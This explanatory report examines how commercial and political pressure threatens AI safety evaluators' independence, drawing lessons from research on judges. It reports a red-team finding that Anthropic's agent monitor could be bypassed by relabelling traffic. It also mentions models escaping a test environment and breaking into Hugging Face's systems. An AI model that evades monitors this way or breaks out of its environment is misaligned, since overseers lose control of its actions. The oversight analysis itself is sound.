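# Keeping AI Safety Evaluators Independent Under Commercial and Political Pressure

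## Who tests AI systems for danger, and how can they be pressured?

An AI safety evaluator is a person or organization that tests an AI system, or the company behind it, for dangerous abilities, behavior or practices and reports the result. The dangers include help with biological or chemical weapons, break-ins to computer networks, and AI agents that act without human knowledge or permission. Evaluators concentrate on frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose models. Some evaluators work for governments, some for the AI companies themselves, and some for outside organizations.

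A company's own safety team usually tests a model first. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, explains in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that this team checks whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to substantially help someone develop a weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers supplement this internal work with outside assessments, at the times and depths they expect to be most informative.

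The best-known government evaluator is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models before and after release. Its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department and has changed its name twice, from the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI and then, in 2026, to CAISSI. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls it "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The center's job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks.

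One outside organization, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Donations fund most of its work. It takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a large amount of free model time from them. By contrast, Apollo Research, known for testing whether models scheme against their developers, generally asks whoever commissions its work to pay a fair market price, but never one that depends on the result (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025).

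An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with access close to that of an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first case, in which one METR staff member spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. One finding was that the monitoring covered only traffic labeled as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so changing a single setting relabeled an agent's traffic and hid it from the monitoring entirely.

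Other evaluations end in a test score, an expert's opinion of how much a model would help a novice, or a list of ways around its safeguards. None of these certifies that a model is safe. The British AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls an evaluation a snapshot and describes the science as too young to support confident assurances of safety. A bad result can still lose a company money, since the company may delay a release or add safeguards that customers dislike while its competitors keep selling. Employees who own shares in the company lose money too, and a government that has staked its economic policy on the industry may also be unhappy with the result.

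### Independence, neutrality and competence

Formal (*de jure*) independence is the independence provided by a constitution, law, charter or contract. Actual (*de facto*) independence is how far a decision-maker decides without yielding to interested parties.

A formally independent evaluator can still be under pressure, even when everyone behaves decently. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The agreements gave the companies no right to approve the published report, so METR's formal independence was fairly strong. Yet METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had shaped the exercise. It let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering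 claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and dropping weak claims is ordinary good practice, but outsiders cannot check whether it would have left out the same claims if it had not needed the companies' goodwill.

Capture happens when an overseer gradually comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, through money, careers, shared outlook or dependence on them for information. Intimidation means changing a decision by threatening the decision-maker with harm, such as violence, lawsuits, sanctions or dismissal. Unlike an intimidated evaluator, a captured one may not realize they have been influenced, and may sincerely believe that the company's view of the risks is correct. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues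 (2026) argue that the conditions for capture already exist in AI, because the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with company staff, and evaluators often share the staff's social circles and ideas about which risks matter.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers practical criteria for judging an evaluator's independence, including whether it can choose what to test without the provider's approval, publish without restriction, continue when the next model comes out, and attack a model in testing without risking its own access. Among twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, funding and model access behind them were at most partially independent. The sample is small, and the result follows partly from the scoring, which counts secure access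 toward independence. The findings still suggest that freedom to publish is not enough to make an evaluator independent.

Evaluators need neutrality as well as independence, because an evaluator protected from outside pressure may still hope for a particular result. Kalkar and colleagues ask evaluators to begin without a preferred result, though evaluators may hold views about AI as long as those views do not settle the finding in advance. A tester with a guaranteed salary for life could still be certain, before running any tests, that AI is harmless or that it will kill everyone. Evaluators must also be competent, since someone independent and neutral can still run a bad test.

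AI evaluators tend to lose some independence as they seek expertise. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has explained that evaluators must keep up with frontier research to judge the companies' increasingly complex safety arguments, so they need to hire people who might otherwise work at those companies. Many experts also own shares in them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that excluding every shareholder from auditing might leave too few qualified people.

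### The levers of pressure

Anyone who wants to change what an evaluator reports can apply pressure through selection, removal, pay and budget, access to the system, control of publication, future job prospects, or threats.

Selection is the least visible of these methods, because a company that picks a lenient evaluator doesn't need to pressure it later. The company can also choose when to be evaluated. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may be readier to commission a one-off review when they expect a favorable result. Removal targets evaluators already in place. Employees and officials can be dismissed, while a company can drop an outside evaluator by letting its contract lapse, without giving a reason.

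When a company pays for its own evaluation, the money may influence the result. A rule like Apollo's, against fees that depend on the result, addresses only part of this problem. Brundage and colleagues observe that an evaluator on a fixed fee may still suspect that its next contract depends on pleasing the client, and that continued access may seem to depend on it too. Refusing company money, as METR does, therefore doesn't fully remove the pressure.

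Evaluators cannot test an AI system without access to it. As of December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had only the access of ordinary users. Kalkar and colleagues also cite reports of extremely short deadlines. Control over access can put pressure on evaluators without any explicit threat. Adan and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Meredith Whittaker, write that researchers who depend on industry's infrastructure face implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access.

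A company that cannot change an evaluator's finding may still be able to keep it from readers. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another outside group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms.

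Career prospects put a slower kind of pressure on evaluators. An evaluator who hopes to join a frontier company next year has a reason to soften criticism of it now. Banking supervision, nuclear power and auditing all impose waiting periods on such moves. The main threats discussed in the literature on AI evaluation are lawsuits and suspended accounts, which researchers can face even when they probe a model in good faith.

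| Lever | Who holds it over a government institute | Who holds it over a company safety team | Who holds it over an outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Ministers and senior officials | Company management | Usually the company under test |
| Removal | Ministers and senior officials | Company management | The company, by ending or not renewing the engagement |
| Pay and budget | Legislature and government | Company management, through salary and shares | Donors, government funders or client companies |
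| Access to the system | AI companies, where testing is voluntary | Company management | The company under test |
| Publication | The parent department, and companies through the terms of access | Company management | The company, through redaction and confidentiality terms |
| Later career | AI companies and other parts of government | Company management and rival companies | AI companies |
| Threats | Politicians, companies and hostile outsiders | Company management, and hostile outsiders | Companies, governments and hostile outsiders |

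Management appears in every row of the company column, which is the basic reason to doubt internal testing as a check on a company, however honest the testers are. Brundage and colleagues do not consider even an internal audit unit somewhat separate from the product teams independent enough to give credible assurance.

Politicians can pressure a government institute because they control its posts and budget, and companies can pressure it because they control the models. Political pressure is a current issue in Washington, where CAISSI's staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An outside evaluator with no government money avoids some of the political pressure but usually depends more on the companies' goodwill.

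### Why compare evaluators with judges?

AI evaluators have a short record to learn from. The UK institute began building its team only in November 2023, and many outside evaluators' contracts are confidential. Judges have a far longer record, and their position is similar in some important respects. Alexander Hamilton, defending the proposed US Constitution in 1788, observed that courts command neither the sword nor the purse and have only their judgment. An AI evaluator also cannot stop a release by force or pay anyone to comply, so its influence depends on other people believing that it reported what it found.

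Judges also rule against governments, rich companies and violent criminals, who may have the means and motive to retaliate. Countries and American states differ widely in how they appoint, pay and remove judges, and judges' decisions are recorded. Researchers have therefore been able to compare these systems for decades, including whether written guarantees make judges independent in practice.

The comparison with courts is limited because AI evaluators generally lack compulsory jurisdiction. A defendant cannot decline to have a case heard, but frontier companies can mostly decline outside testing. Brundage and colleagues found that participation in such testing was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers, and any company could have left METR's 2026 exercise without explaining why to the public. Evaluators may be closer to private arbitrators, whom the parties choose and pay.

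Legislators have begun to change this, but only in part. Kalkar and colleagues describe an Illinois law that will require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028, but the developer hires the auditor. California's 2026 law creates a status for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private bodies that a state approves to check AI systems or companies, but it doesn't require developers to use one.

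A court can also order people to produce evidence and punish them for refusing. But when METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Such an evaluator can do little except report what it could not examine. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without justification, as established auditing standards allow. Doing so puts pressure on the company only if the evaluator controls its own report.

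Judges normally publish their reasons, which exposes them to criticism but also protects them, because readers can often tell an unpopular ruling from a corrupt one. Redactions and confidential contracts weaken this protection for AI evaluators, who also have no settled body of law to cite. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges a lack of technical standards for testing frontier capabilities. Without such standards, a company can more easily dismiss an unwelcome finding as the result of poor methods, and sometimes the methods will in fact be poor.

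Judges' decisions can also be appealed, which gives the losing side an alternative to attacking the judge and gives everyone a remedy when a well-protected judge is wrong. Kalkar and colleagues propose rough equivalents for AI, with an arbitration authority that has binding power over disputes about access and a separate panel of evaluators to review contested findings. Most AI evaluators have nothing similar. A company that honestly thinks its evaluator is mistaken can argue with it, but if that fails, the company has only the levers in the table. Giving the evaluator a judge's security without an appeals process would block those levers and provide no other way to correct a bad finding.

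These differences weaken some lessons more than others. Evidence about how judges are appointed, removed, paid and intimidated can be applied to AI evaluators with caution, because they face those pressures too. It helps much less with access, because the law settled that question for judges long ago. Inspectors are a closer match, since they also have to work on another organization's premises and with its records. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and the operator cannot refuse to let them in.

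## Do written guarantees make judges independent in practice?

Many governments break their constitutions' promises of independent courts. Hayo and Voigt (2003), in *Explaining de facto judicial independence*, discuss why a government might write protections for judges that it has little intention of honoring. The protections may please voters, foreign investors or aid agencies, or Western consultants may have recommended them. Honoring them is less attractive than writing them, because an independent court can force the government to abandon a policy it likes.

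An AI evaluator's charter or contract can promise independence much as a constitution does for judges, but few of these documents have been seriously tested yet. Constitutions have been tested many times, and researchers still disagree about how much their written guarantees matter.

### How to measure an independent court

Researchers first have to define judicial independence, and *An Evaluation of Cross-National Measures of Judicial Independence* (Ríos-Figueroa and Staton, 2012) separates two meanings, autonomy and influence. A judge is autonomous if she decides cases according to her own view of them, and influential if she can also expect the government to obey her rulings. A judge who rules against a minister and is ignored has autonomy without influence, as does an AI evaluator that reports a danger in a model the company releases anyway.

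Nobody can observe either quality directly, and counting rulings against the government is a poor substitute. A timid court can build up an excellent record of government compliance by avoiding controversial cases or by ordering the government to do only what it was already willing to do. Ruling against a law doesn't always take courage, either. Linzer and Staton (2015), in *A Global Measure of Judicial Independence, 1948–2012*, note that leaders are sometimes glad when a court strikes down a policy they never wanted to pass.

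Many researchers therefore rely on ratings by outside observers. The political scientists Howard and Carey, for example, used the US State Department's annual human rights reports to grade each country's high court on a three-level scale. A court earned the top grade if it functioned independently of the executive and legislature, was relatively free of corruption, and gave criminal defendants basic due process. A court could fail the due process condition while deciding every case as it saw fit, so the scale measures something besides independence. Two other well-known ratings draw on the same State Department reports, so one mistaken report can distort all three. Raters also know some countries much better than others. Linzer and Staton note that far more people are knowledgeable about Russia than about Suriname.

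Lars Feld and Stefan Voigt tried to avoid opinion as far as possible. For a 2003 study they asked experts in each country for facts about its highest court, and Voigt, Gutmann and Feld (2014), in *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence, a Dozen Years On*, repeated the survey for the years 1970 to 2010. Their measure of actual independence has eight parts:

- how long judges really serve
- whether that matches the term the law gives them
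- whether the government has removed any judge early
- whether it has changed the number of judges
- whether judges' pay has kept up with prices
- what has happened to the court's budget
- whether the government has changed the court's legal framework
- whether it carries out the court's rulings

The mark for length of service is full if judges serve an average term of twenty years or more, and the mark for removals is zero if even one judge is removed early. The overall score is the average of the parts and falls between 0 and 1.

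Voigt and colleagues admit that a court could score very well for independence if a dictator filled it with family and friends, because the dictator would have no reason to fire them, cut their pay or reduce the court's budget. Judges may serve for a long time because they are protected from removal, or because they have never given anyone a reason to remove them. Judging an AI evaluator's independence by how rarely its staff lose their jobs would have the same problem.

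Several of the later studies use a score that Linzer and Staton built by combining eight existing measures, including Howard and Carey's grades and the Feld-Voigt measure of actual independence. The score runs from 0 to 1 and covers 200 countries from 1948 to 2012. Their statistical model treats each measure as an imperfect estimate of a judiciary's real independence in a given year, which can't be observed directly. The model estimates how informative each measure is from the way the measures move together. It assumes that a country's courts usually change little from year to year but allows for abrupt jumps, and it gives every score a margin of uncertainty.

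Combining measures reduces random error but not errors that the measures share. Coverage is also patchy, and one of the eight measures, a survey of business executives, lacks data for 94% of the country-years. Some measures are only distantly related to courts, such as the share of a country's money that people keep in banks (on the theory that they use banks when they trust the state to protect property). Another measure rates law and order, but Ríos-Figueroa and Staton point out that this rating can be fairly high in an orderly country with little sign of judicial independence, as it is in Cuba.

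Poorer countries have the most missing data and the largest measurement errors. A researcher who checks a result by swapping one measure for another will therefore tend to be left with the countries on which the measures agree anyway, and will be more confident than the evidence justifies.

The measures do agree about the worst cases. *Assaults on Judicial Independence under the Pretense of Modernization* (2025), a study of Venezuela, compared its own index with Linzer and Staton's score and with indices of the rule of law, and found correlations of 0.82 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Venezuela ranked last in every comparison. Such scores can probably identify a collapsed court system, but they are much less reliable for small differences between two countries or between one year and the next.

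### A weak link between paper and practice

Hayo and Voigt used the Feld-Voigt measures for 80 countries and found a correlation of 0.22 between formal and actual independence, so formal independence alone would account for about 5% of the variation in actual independence. When they considered other explanations, formal independence was still one of five factors associated with more independent courts. The others were public confidence in the legal system, higher income per person, political instability, and a parliamentary rather than a presidential system. In the version of the study published in 2007, formal independence was the best predictor, though its effect was still small.

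Ríos-Figueroa and Staton reviewed 13 measures of judicial independence and found formal and actual independence "at best weakly correlated", and in some cases negatively correlated. The three measures of formal independence also barely agreed with one another. One index mainly covered judges' tenure and the legal force of their decisions, while only the Feld-Voigt index included who appoints judges. Whether formal protections seem to work may therefore depend on which protections a researcher counts.

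When Voigt and colleagues repeated the survey with 114 countries, they found a correlation of -0.01 between formal and actual independence. Some of this weakness may come from poor measurement. Countries' new scores correlated with their scores from a decade earlier at only 0.47 for formal independence and 0.35 for actual independence. Some courts and laws had changed over that decade, but if all of the change in scores were error, even a perfect relationship between formal and actual independence would appear as a correlation of only about 0.4. The earlier figure of 0.22 would then suggest a much stronger relationship, but correcting for the same error would leave the correlation of -0.01 near zero. The measure of actual independence does capture something real, since countries that scored higher on it had faster economic growth between 1990 and 2008. Formal independence had no such connection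 with growth.

Comparing countries at one moment cannot show what happens after a country changes its rules. Hayo and Voigt (2018), in *The Long-Term Relationship Between De Jure and De Facto Judicial Independence*, therefore followed 49 countries from 1955 to 2015 and 87 countries from 1975 to 2015, measuring actual independence with an updated version of Linzer and Staton's score. They found a positive relationship between written and actual independence. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Puzzling Long-Term Relationship Between De Jure and De Facto Judicial Independence*, they had used 50 countries over 50 years and found a negative one. Because the relationship changed sign when they extended their sample, it is not a firm basis for designing institutions.

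The size of the relationship is uncertain too. In Hayo and Voigt's basic model for the longer period, a country that moved from the bottom of the formal scale to the top would gain 0.27 on the scale of actual independence. Few countries move that far, and a more typical difference in formal rules was associated with a gain of about 0.06. When they used a model that accounts for how closely each year's score resembles the last, the 0.27 fell to 0.007. The relationship was more consistent outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Among OECD members, it was positive in the longer period but indistinguishable from zero in the shorter one.

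Their tests of timing gave little evidence that courts become independent first and acquire the matching rules later, which is modestly encouraging for anyone hoping to create independence through written rules. In the short run, though, improvements in the rules were associated with no gain in actual independence, or even a slight loss.

### Why protections may work only in combination

Adding protections together in an index implies that each one helps by itself. Melton and Ginsburg (2014), in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, argue that protections depend on one another. Suppose a constitution scores 1 on eleven of the twelve items in the Feld-Voigt index of formal independence and 0 on the removal of judges. Averaging gives 0.92, but if the president can dismiss judges at will, the other eleven protections may do little to protect them. Multiplying the items, which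 gives 0, may then be more accurate. Voigt and colleagues mention Ginsburg and Melton's suggestion to multiply some of the components, but they kept adding so that their new results would be comparable with the old ones.

Melton and Ginsburg ask who would defend a rule if the government broke it. A ban on cutting judges' pay benefits the judges, who cannot enforce it themselves. A rule that the legislature must approve the president's nominees has a stronger defender. A president who ignores it takes power from the legislature, so legislators have a reason to resist even if they care nothing for the courts. This kind of protection is self-enforcing because several bodies share a power and each has reason to defend its share.

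Ordinary citizens are less reliable defenders, for reasons Hayo and Voigt gave in their 2003 paper. Everyone benefits when somebody stops the government from meddling with the courts, so each person is tempted to leave the protesting to others. Many people won't notice the meddling unless a free press reports it. Groups already organized for another purpose can respond more easily. A legislature with a share in appointments is already organized, and it knows at once when the president has bypassed it.

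A single gap in the written guarantees can defeat the others. If several bodies choose the judges but the president alone can dismiss them, he can keep dismissing judges until the court complies. If dismissal needs several bodies but the president alone fills vacancies, he can wait for judges to retire and replace them with loyalists, whom life tenure would then protect.

Melton and Ginsburg tested these ideas on 192 countries from 1960 to 2008, again using Linzer and Staton's score to measure actual independence. They checked each constitution for six features: a declaration that the courts are independent, life tenure, a selection procedure involving several bodies, a removal procedure involving several bodies, a list of permitted grounds for removal, and a ban on cutting sitting judges' pay. After they controlled for other differences between countries, no single feature had a statistically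 significant effect.

One combination of guarantees, the shared selection procedure together with the shared removal procedure, was associated with about 0.07 more independence in authoritarian states (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.13). There was no clear effect in democracies. The gain is modest, at about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores in Hayo and Voigt's longer panel (0.33), a measure of how widely countries differ.

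### How far to trust the combination

Melton and Ginsburg's result is a correlation. An authoritarian ruler who agrees to share control of judicial appointments may already face rivals strong enough to protect the courts, whatever the constitution says. Few authoritarian states have both rules, so a handful of unusual ones could produce much of the effect. The six features also make fifteen possible pairs, any one of which might look important by chance. Melton and Ginsburg had a theory about which protections should reinforce each other, which reduces the risk of a chance finding but doesn't remove it.

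Some of the apparent effect of sharing the powers to appoint and remove judges could also come from how the outcome was measured. One of the eight measures in Linzer and Staton's score is a rating by the political scientists Cingranelli and Richards. According to Ríos-Figueroa and Staton, a country can get that rating's top grade only if it has certain formal rules, including one that stops the president or justice minister from directly appointing or removing judges. Raters may therefore have given credit for the rules themselves. This rating probably doesn't explain the whole result, because it is only one of eight measures and nearly half its data are missing.

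Life tenure and protected salaries may help even if their measured effects are not statistically significant, because the data may be too crude to show what they do. Constitutions rarely change, so there are few before-and-after cases to study. Countries may also adopt a protection because their courts are already in trouble, which can make it look ineffective even where it helped. Studies of individual judges' decisions and of judicial pay can detect effects that national scores would miss.

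Twenty countries were democratic throughout the period, and none of them had the favored combination as Melton and Ginsburg coded it. Their median score was 0.94 on a scale that stops at 1, so a country doesn't need the combination to have independent courts. But a score that high leaves almost no room for improvement, and the lack of a clear effect in democracies is weak evidence about whether shared appointments would help a democracy whose courts came under attack.

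Something else must have protected the courts in those twenty countries. It may have been partly ordinary laws and customs, which a comparison of constitutions misses, and partly trust among citizens. In the European Union, citizens of member states with more of the usual formal protections tend to see their courts as less independent, which Hayo and Voigt cite as consistent with the short-run losses in their panel. But countries where people generally trust one another tend to have more independent courts and fewer written protections, and that alone could produce the EU pattern even if the protections do no harm. A new AI institute has no long-standing customs to protect it, so in that respect it may resemble a court in a young state more than one in an old democracy, though this is an analogy and nobody has measured the resemblance.

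### What happened when governments attacked their courts

Türkiye's government took over the Constitutional Court without having to dismiss any sitting judges. In September 2010, voters approved constitutional amendments that enlarged the court from eleven members to seventeen, which let the governing party fill new seats with its own appointees. The government presented the changes as bringing Türkiye into line with European practice, and some looked like improvements on paper. For instance, the council that appoints, promotes, transfers and suspends judges gained members elected by their peers. But intimidation prevailed in those elections, and the government ended up with a sympathetic council.

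Garoupa and Spruk (2024), in *Populist Constitutional Backsliding and Judicial Independence*, estimated the damage by constructing an artificial Türkiye that never had the reform. They gave other Mediterranean countries weights of zero or more, adding up to 1, so that the weighted average of their judicial independence scores tracked Türkiye's as closely as possible before 2010. The estimated effect in any later year is Türkiye's actual score minus that year's weighted average. Türkiye's score quickly fell below the weighted average and had not recovered by 2021, when the data end. A 2017 referendum greatly expanded the president's powers over the judicial council but had no detectable further effect, as little judicial independence remained by then.

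The method cannot separate the effects of the 2010 reform from those of later events. In late 2013 prosecutors charged businesspeople and ruling-party politicians with corruption, and the government responded by removing or reassigning hundreds of judges and prosecutors and bringing the judicial council under the Ministry of Justice. After the failed coup of 2016, it purged more than a quarter of all judges and prosecutors. Garoupa and Spruk regard 2010 as the structural break, and the packed council may well have made the later purges easier. But the same amendments might have done less damage to the courts in a country that never had a coup attempt.

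Türkiye's experience fits the idea that one gap can undo the other protections. It also shows a limit of self-enforcing protection, since sharing a power among several bodies works only while the bodies are really separate. If one party controls them all, nobody in office loses anything when the government ignores or rewrites the division of powers. Melton and Ginsburg's results are consistent with this, since the combined effect of selection and removal rules was strongest in authoritarian regimes and wherever the executive faced checks on its authority.

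More recent work supports this part of the theory. Hayo and Voigt (2024), in *Judicial Independence*, studied the gap between formal and actual independence around the world from 1950 to 2018 and found that judges very commonly have less independence in practice than on paper. The gap was smaller in countries with more veto players (people or bodies whose agreement the government needs before it can change policy), a freer press and more democracy, and larger in countries with more corruption. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because it depends on how researchers align two scales that measure different things. In Hayo and Voigt's earlier panel, the average formal score was 0.27 and the average actual score was 0.57, which, taken literally, would mean that most governments delivered more than they had promised. The correlations with veto players and press freedom are less sensitive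 to this problem, but they don't establish causation.

Attacks on courts also differ in how much harm they do. Aydin-Cakir, cited by Garoupa and Spruk, used the same method on Hungary and Poland and found that the Polish government's measures damaged judicial independence more than the Hungarian government's did.

Judges in Europe have the backing of outside courts that no national government can pack by itself. In *Judicial Independence in European Constitutional Law*, Bustos Gisbert reviews dozens of judgments on judicial independence by the European Court of Human Rights and the European Court of Justice. He finds that they are developing a newer idea, that judges themselves have a right to independence, as a final safeguard. These courts have a stake in judicial independence, but they still rely on governments to obey, so even an independent ruling in a judge's favor may have little influence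 at home.

Government agencies resemble AI institutes more than courts do in some ways, and the evidence on them is mixed. According to research reviewed by Voigt and colleagues, a central bank's legal independence predicts stable prices well only in OECD countries. In less developed countries, how often the bank's governor is replaced is a much better predictor. Courts show nearly the opposite pattern, with a steadier link between rules and practice outside the OECD, although stable prices and independent judges are very different outcomes. Voigt also studied competition agencies, which police monopolies and mergers, and found little difference between their formal and actual independence. For most other public agencies where researchers have measured both, the correlation is low, as it is for courts.

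## How do appointment, reappointment and removal change what judges decide?

National scores are weak evidence of why a particular judge ruled as they did. Individual rulings are better evidence because researchers can sometimes compare similar cases whose judges differ in only one important respect, such as who chose them or how soon they need approval to keep the job.

### Who chooses the judge

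Until April 2010, Pakistan's president appointed the judges of its high courts. These courts hear citizens' complaints against the government, many of them about seized land. A constitutional amendment then gave the power of appointment to a commission made up mostly of senior judges. The government won about half of its cases before the reform and about 40% afterward. That drop alone is weak evidence that the reform changed rulings, because military rule had ended only two years earlier and other parts of the constitution were changing too.

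*The impact of Presidential appointment of judges* (Mehmood, 2021) avoids this problem by using judges' birthdays. High court judges must retire at 62, so some benches (specialized groups of about seven judges) happened to lose members in 2010 and received replacements from the commission, while others had no vacancies that year. In a random sample of about 8,500 cases from 1986 to 2019, the government's share of wins on a bench fell by about 2 percentage points for every 10% of the bench's judges who retired in 2010, or nearly 3 points for one retirement on a bench of seven.

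Retirements in 2007, 2008 and 2009, when the president still filled the vacancies, had no such effect, so the arrival of new judges was not itself the cause. The reform also made no difference in ordinary criminal cases, where the government prosecutes but has little political stake in the result. The commission's appointees were about 35% less likely than the president's to have run for political office. Their job security was the same, since about nine in ten judges serve until their 62nd birthday under either system. The president's influence came from choosing people who would rule his way without further pressure.

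Hashimoto, Park and Wu, in *Computational Reproducibility of "The Impact of Presidential Appointment of Judges"*, reran the study's code and found no serious errors. That is reassuring about the calculations but doesn't settle how to interpret the results. Ijaz, in *Judicial Appointments in Pakistan*, argues that judges already dominated appointments before 2010. If so, moving appointments from the president to a commission changed less than it seems, which makes the size of the effect harder to explain. The estimate also depends on one year's retirements across 64 benches.

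If Mehmood is right, a sympathetic director picked by a minister to run an AI institute would stay sympathetic even with a guaranteed job.

### The approach of a renewal date

Trial judges in Washington State stand for election every four years. Challengers must file by late July of the election year, and if nobody files, the judge keeps the seat for another term. Berdejó and Yuchtman (2012), in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics*, examined 18,447 sentences for assault, murder, rape and robbery between 1995 and 2006. They compared sentences that the same judge gave at different points in the election cycle, holding constant the type of crime, the defendant's record and the state's recommended sentencing range.

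The study measured a judge's distance from electoral pressure as the number of days until the next filing deadline divided by 1,461, the number of days in four years. This distance falls from 1 at the start of a cycle to 0 at the deadline, and that change added 6.8 months to a sentence.

The average sentence was 67.2 months, and the average case came about halfway through the cycle. If sentences rise linearly over the cycle, they average about 63.8 months at the start and 70.6 at the end. Suppose a judge sentences a defendant with an average case 30 days before the deadline. The distance is 30/1,461, or 0.02, and the expected sentence is about 70.5 months. No challenger files, and 30 days after the deadline the same judge sentences another defendant with an identical case. The next deadline is 1,431 days away, so the distance is 0.98 and the expected sentence is about 63.9 months. The first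 defendant's expected sentence is about six and a half months longer because the hearing came two months earlier.

Several checks suggest that elections caused the sentencing cycle. Judges who were about to retire showed no cycle, and neither did sentences for less serious crimes, which voters hear little about. Sentences became shorter just after the judges' own election cycles ended, but not after those of other elected officials. Lawyers could still be part of the explanation, because more than 88% of these cases ended in plea agreements, and lawyers may bargain differently when they know a judge faces an election. Berdejó and Yuchtman looked for signs of this and found few.

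Much of the extra prison time came from sentences above the recommended range, which became 50% more common over the cycle. Pressure has more effect where decision-makers have discretion, and AI evaluators have plenty of discretion because they lack settled technical standards.

Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, found a similar pattern in 22,095 Pennsylvania sentences for assault, rape and robbery during the 1990s. Pennsylvania's judges should feel less pressure from voters, because they serve ten-year terms and then face a yes-or-no vote with no opponent. But judges about to face the voters favored sentences 2.9 to 4.3 months longer than judges at the start of a term, depending on which other factors the model included. The median sentence was about 12 months. In total, Huber and Gordon attributed between 1,818 and 2,705 years of imprisonment to the approach of elections.

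These judges had little statistical reason to worry. In ten states between 1964 and 1998, only 52 of 4,588 judges (1.1%) lost a retention vote. In Washington, 39 of the 456 judges who filed for re-election drew an opponent in the primary. Huber and Gordon explain that judges worry anyway because voters know almost nothing about them, so a single notorious case can decide a vote. A lenient sentence may make the news if the prisoner commits another crime, whereas a sentence that was too long rarely does. A nervous judge therefore guards against leniency more carefully as the vote approaches, even if nobody gives an order or makes a threat.

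Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015), in *Judicial Decision Making*, also studied Pennsylvania but found that judges known for severity became more lenient before elections, while those known for leniency became more severe. Huber and Gordon's theory predicts that no judge becomes more lenient, so the two accounts conflict over what judges fear. In both accounts, a defendant's sentence depends partly on how soon the judge faces election.

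The effect appears in some states but not others. Dippel and Poyker (2019), in *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, applied the same method to sentences from ten states. They found clear cycles only in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina, the only three of the ten that earlier researchers had written about. Their estimates for Georgia, Kentucky and Minnesota were precise enough to conclude that there was no cycle. Results for Alabama, Colorado and Tennessee were inconclusive, and Virginia, where the legislature appoints and reappoints judges, showed no significant cycle. The earlier work therefore made such cycles look much more common than they are. Dippel and Poyker found stronger cycles where judicial races attracted more donors and challengers, as one would expect, but ten states are too few to establish the reason.

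Some judges need the governor, rather than voters, to renew their job. *Are Appointed Judges Strategic Too?* (Shepherd, 2009) used more than 28,000 state supreme court decisions from 1995 to 1998 to study civil cases in which part of the state government was a litigant. Judges who needed the governor to reappoint them were about 7 percentage points more likely to vote for the executive branch than judges who faced an unopposed retention vote. This tendency grew by about 1.6 points with each year closer to reappointment. A companion study, *The Influence of Retention Politics on Judges' Voting* (Shepherd, 2009), found that judges also leaned toward the usual policies of whichever party would decide whether to keep them.

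Differences between states could have other causes, as Shepherd acknowledges. States where governors reappoint judges may have laws that favor the executive, or governors who break the law less often. But neither would easily explain why the same kind of judge rules in the governor's favor more often as reappointment approaches.

Shepherd also estimates that favoritism toward governors fell only from 7 points to 5 in judges' last term before mandatory retirement. Shepherd reports this as the favoritism disappearing, but the estimate lost statistical significance largely because there were about a tenth as many votes to analyze. Judges who had depended on the legislature still favored the executive branch by about 12 points in their last term, when they had nothing more to gain. Some of them may have felt loyal to the people who appointed them, or agreed with them.

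Judges mostly deny the influence. Judicature (2019) describes interviews with 37 sitting state supreme court justices, about a tenth of the national total, who rarely said that re-selection pressure affects outcomes. They have a reputation to protect, but they may also be sincere. An extra six months on a sentence of more than five years is easy to justify in any one case, and the pattern becomes visible only across thousands of cases.

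### Promotions and postings

Japan's lower-court judges usually join the courts in their late twenties, almost always win reappointment every ten years until they are 65, and have a constitutional guarantee against pay cuts. But a personnel office called the Secretariat moves them to new posts about every three years. It decides who works in Tokyo, who goes to a provincial branch office and how fast each judge climbs the pay scale. Career judges run the Secretariat under the Supreme Court's supervision. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) controlled parliament from 1955 to 1993, and its prime ministers appointed the Supreme Court's justices.

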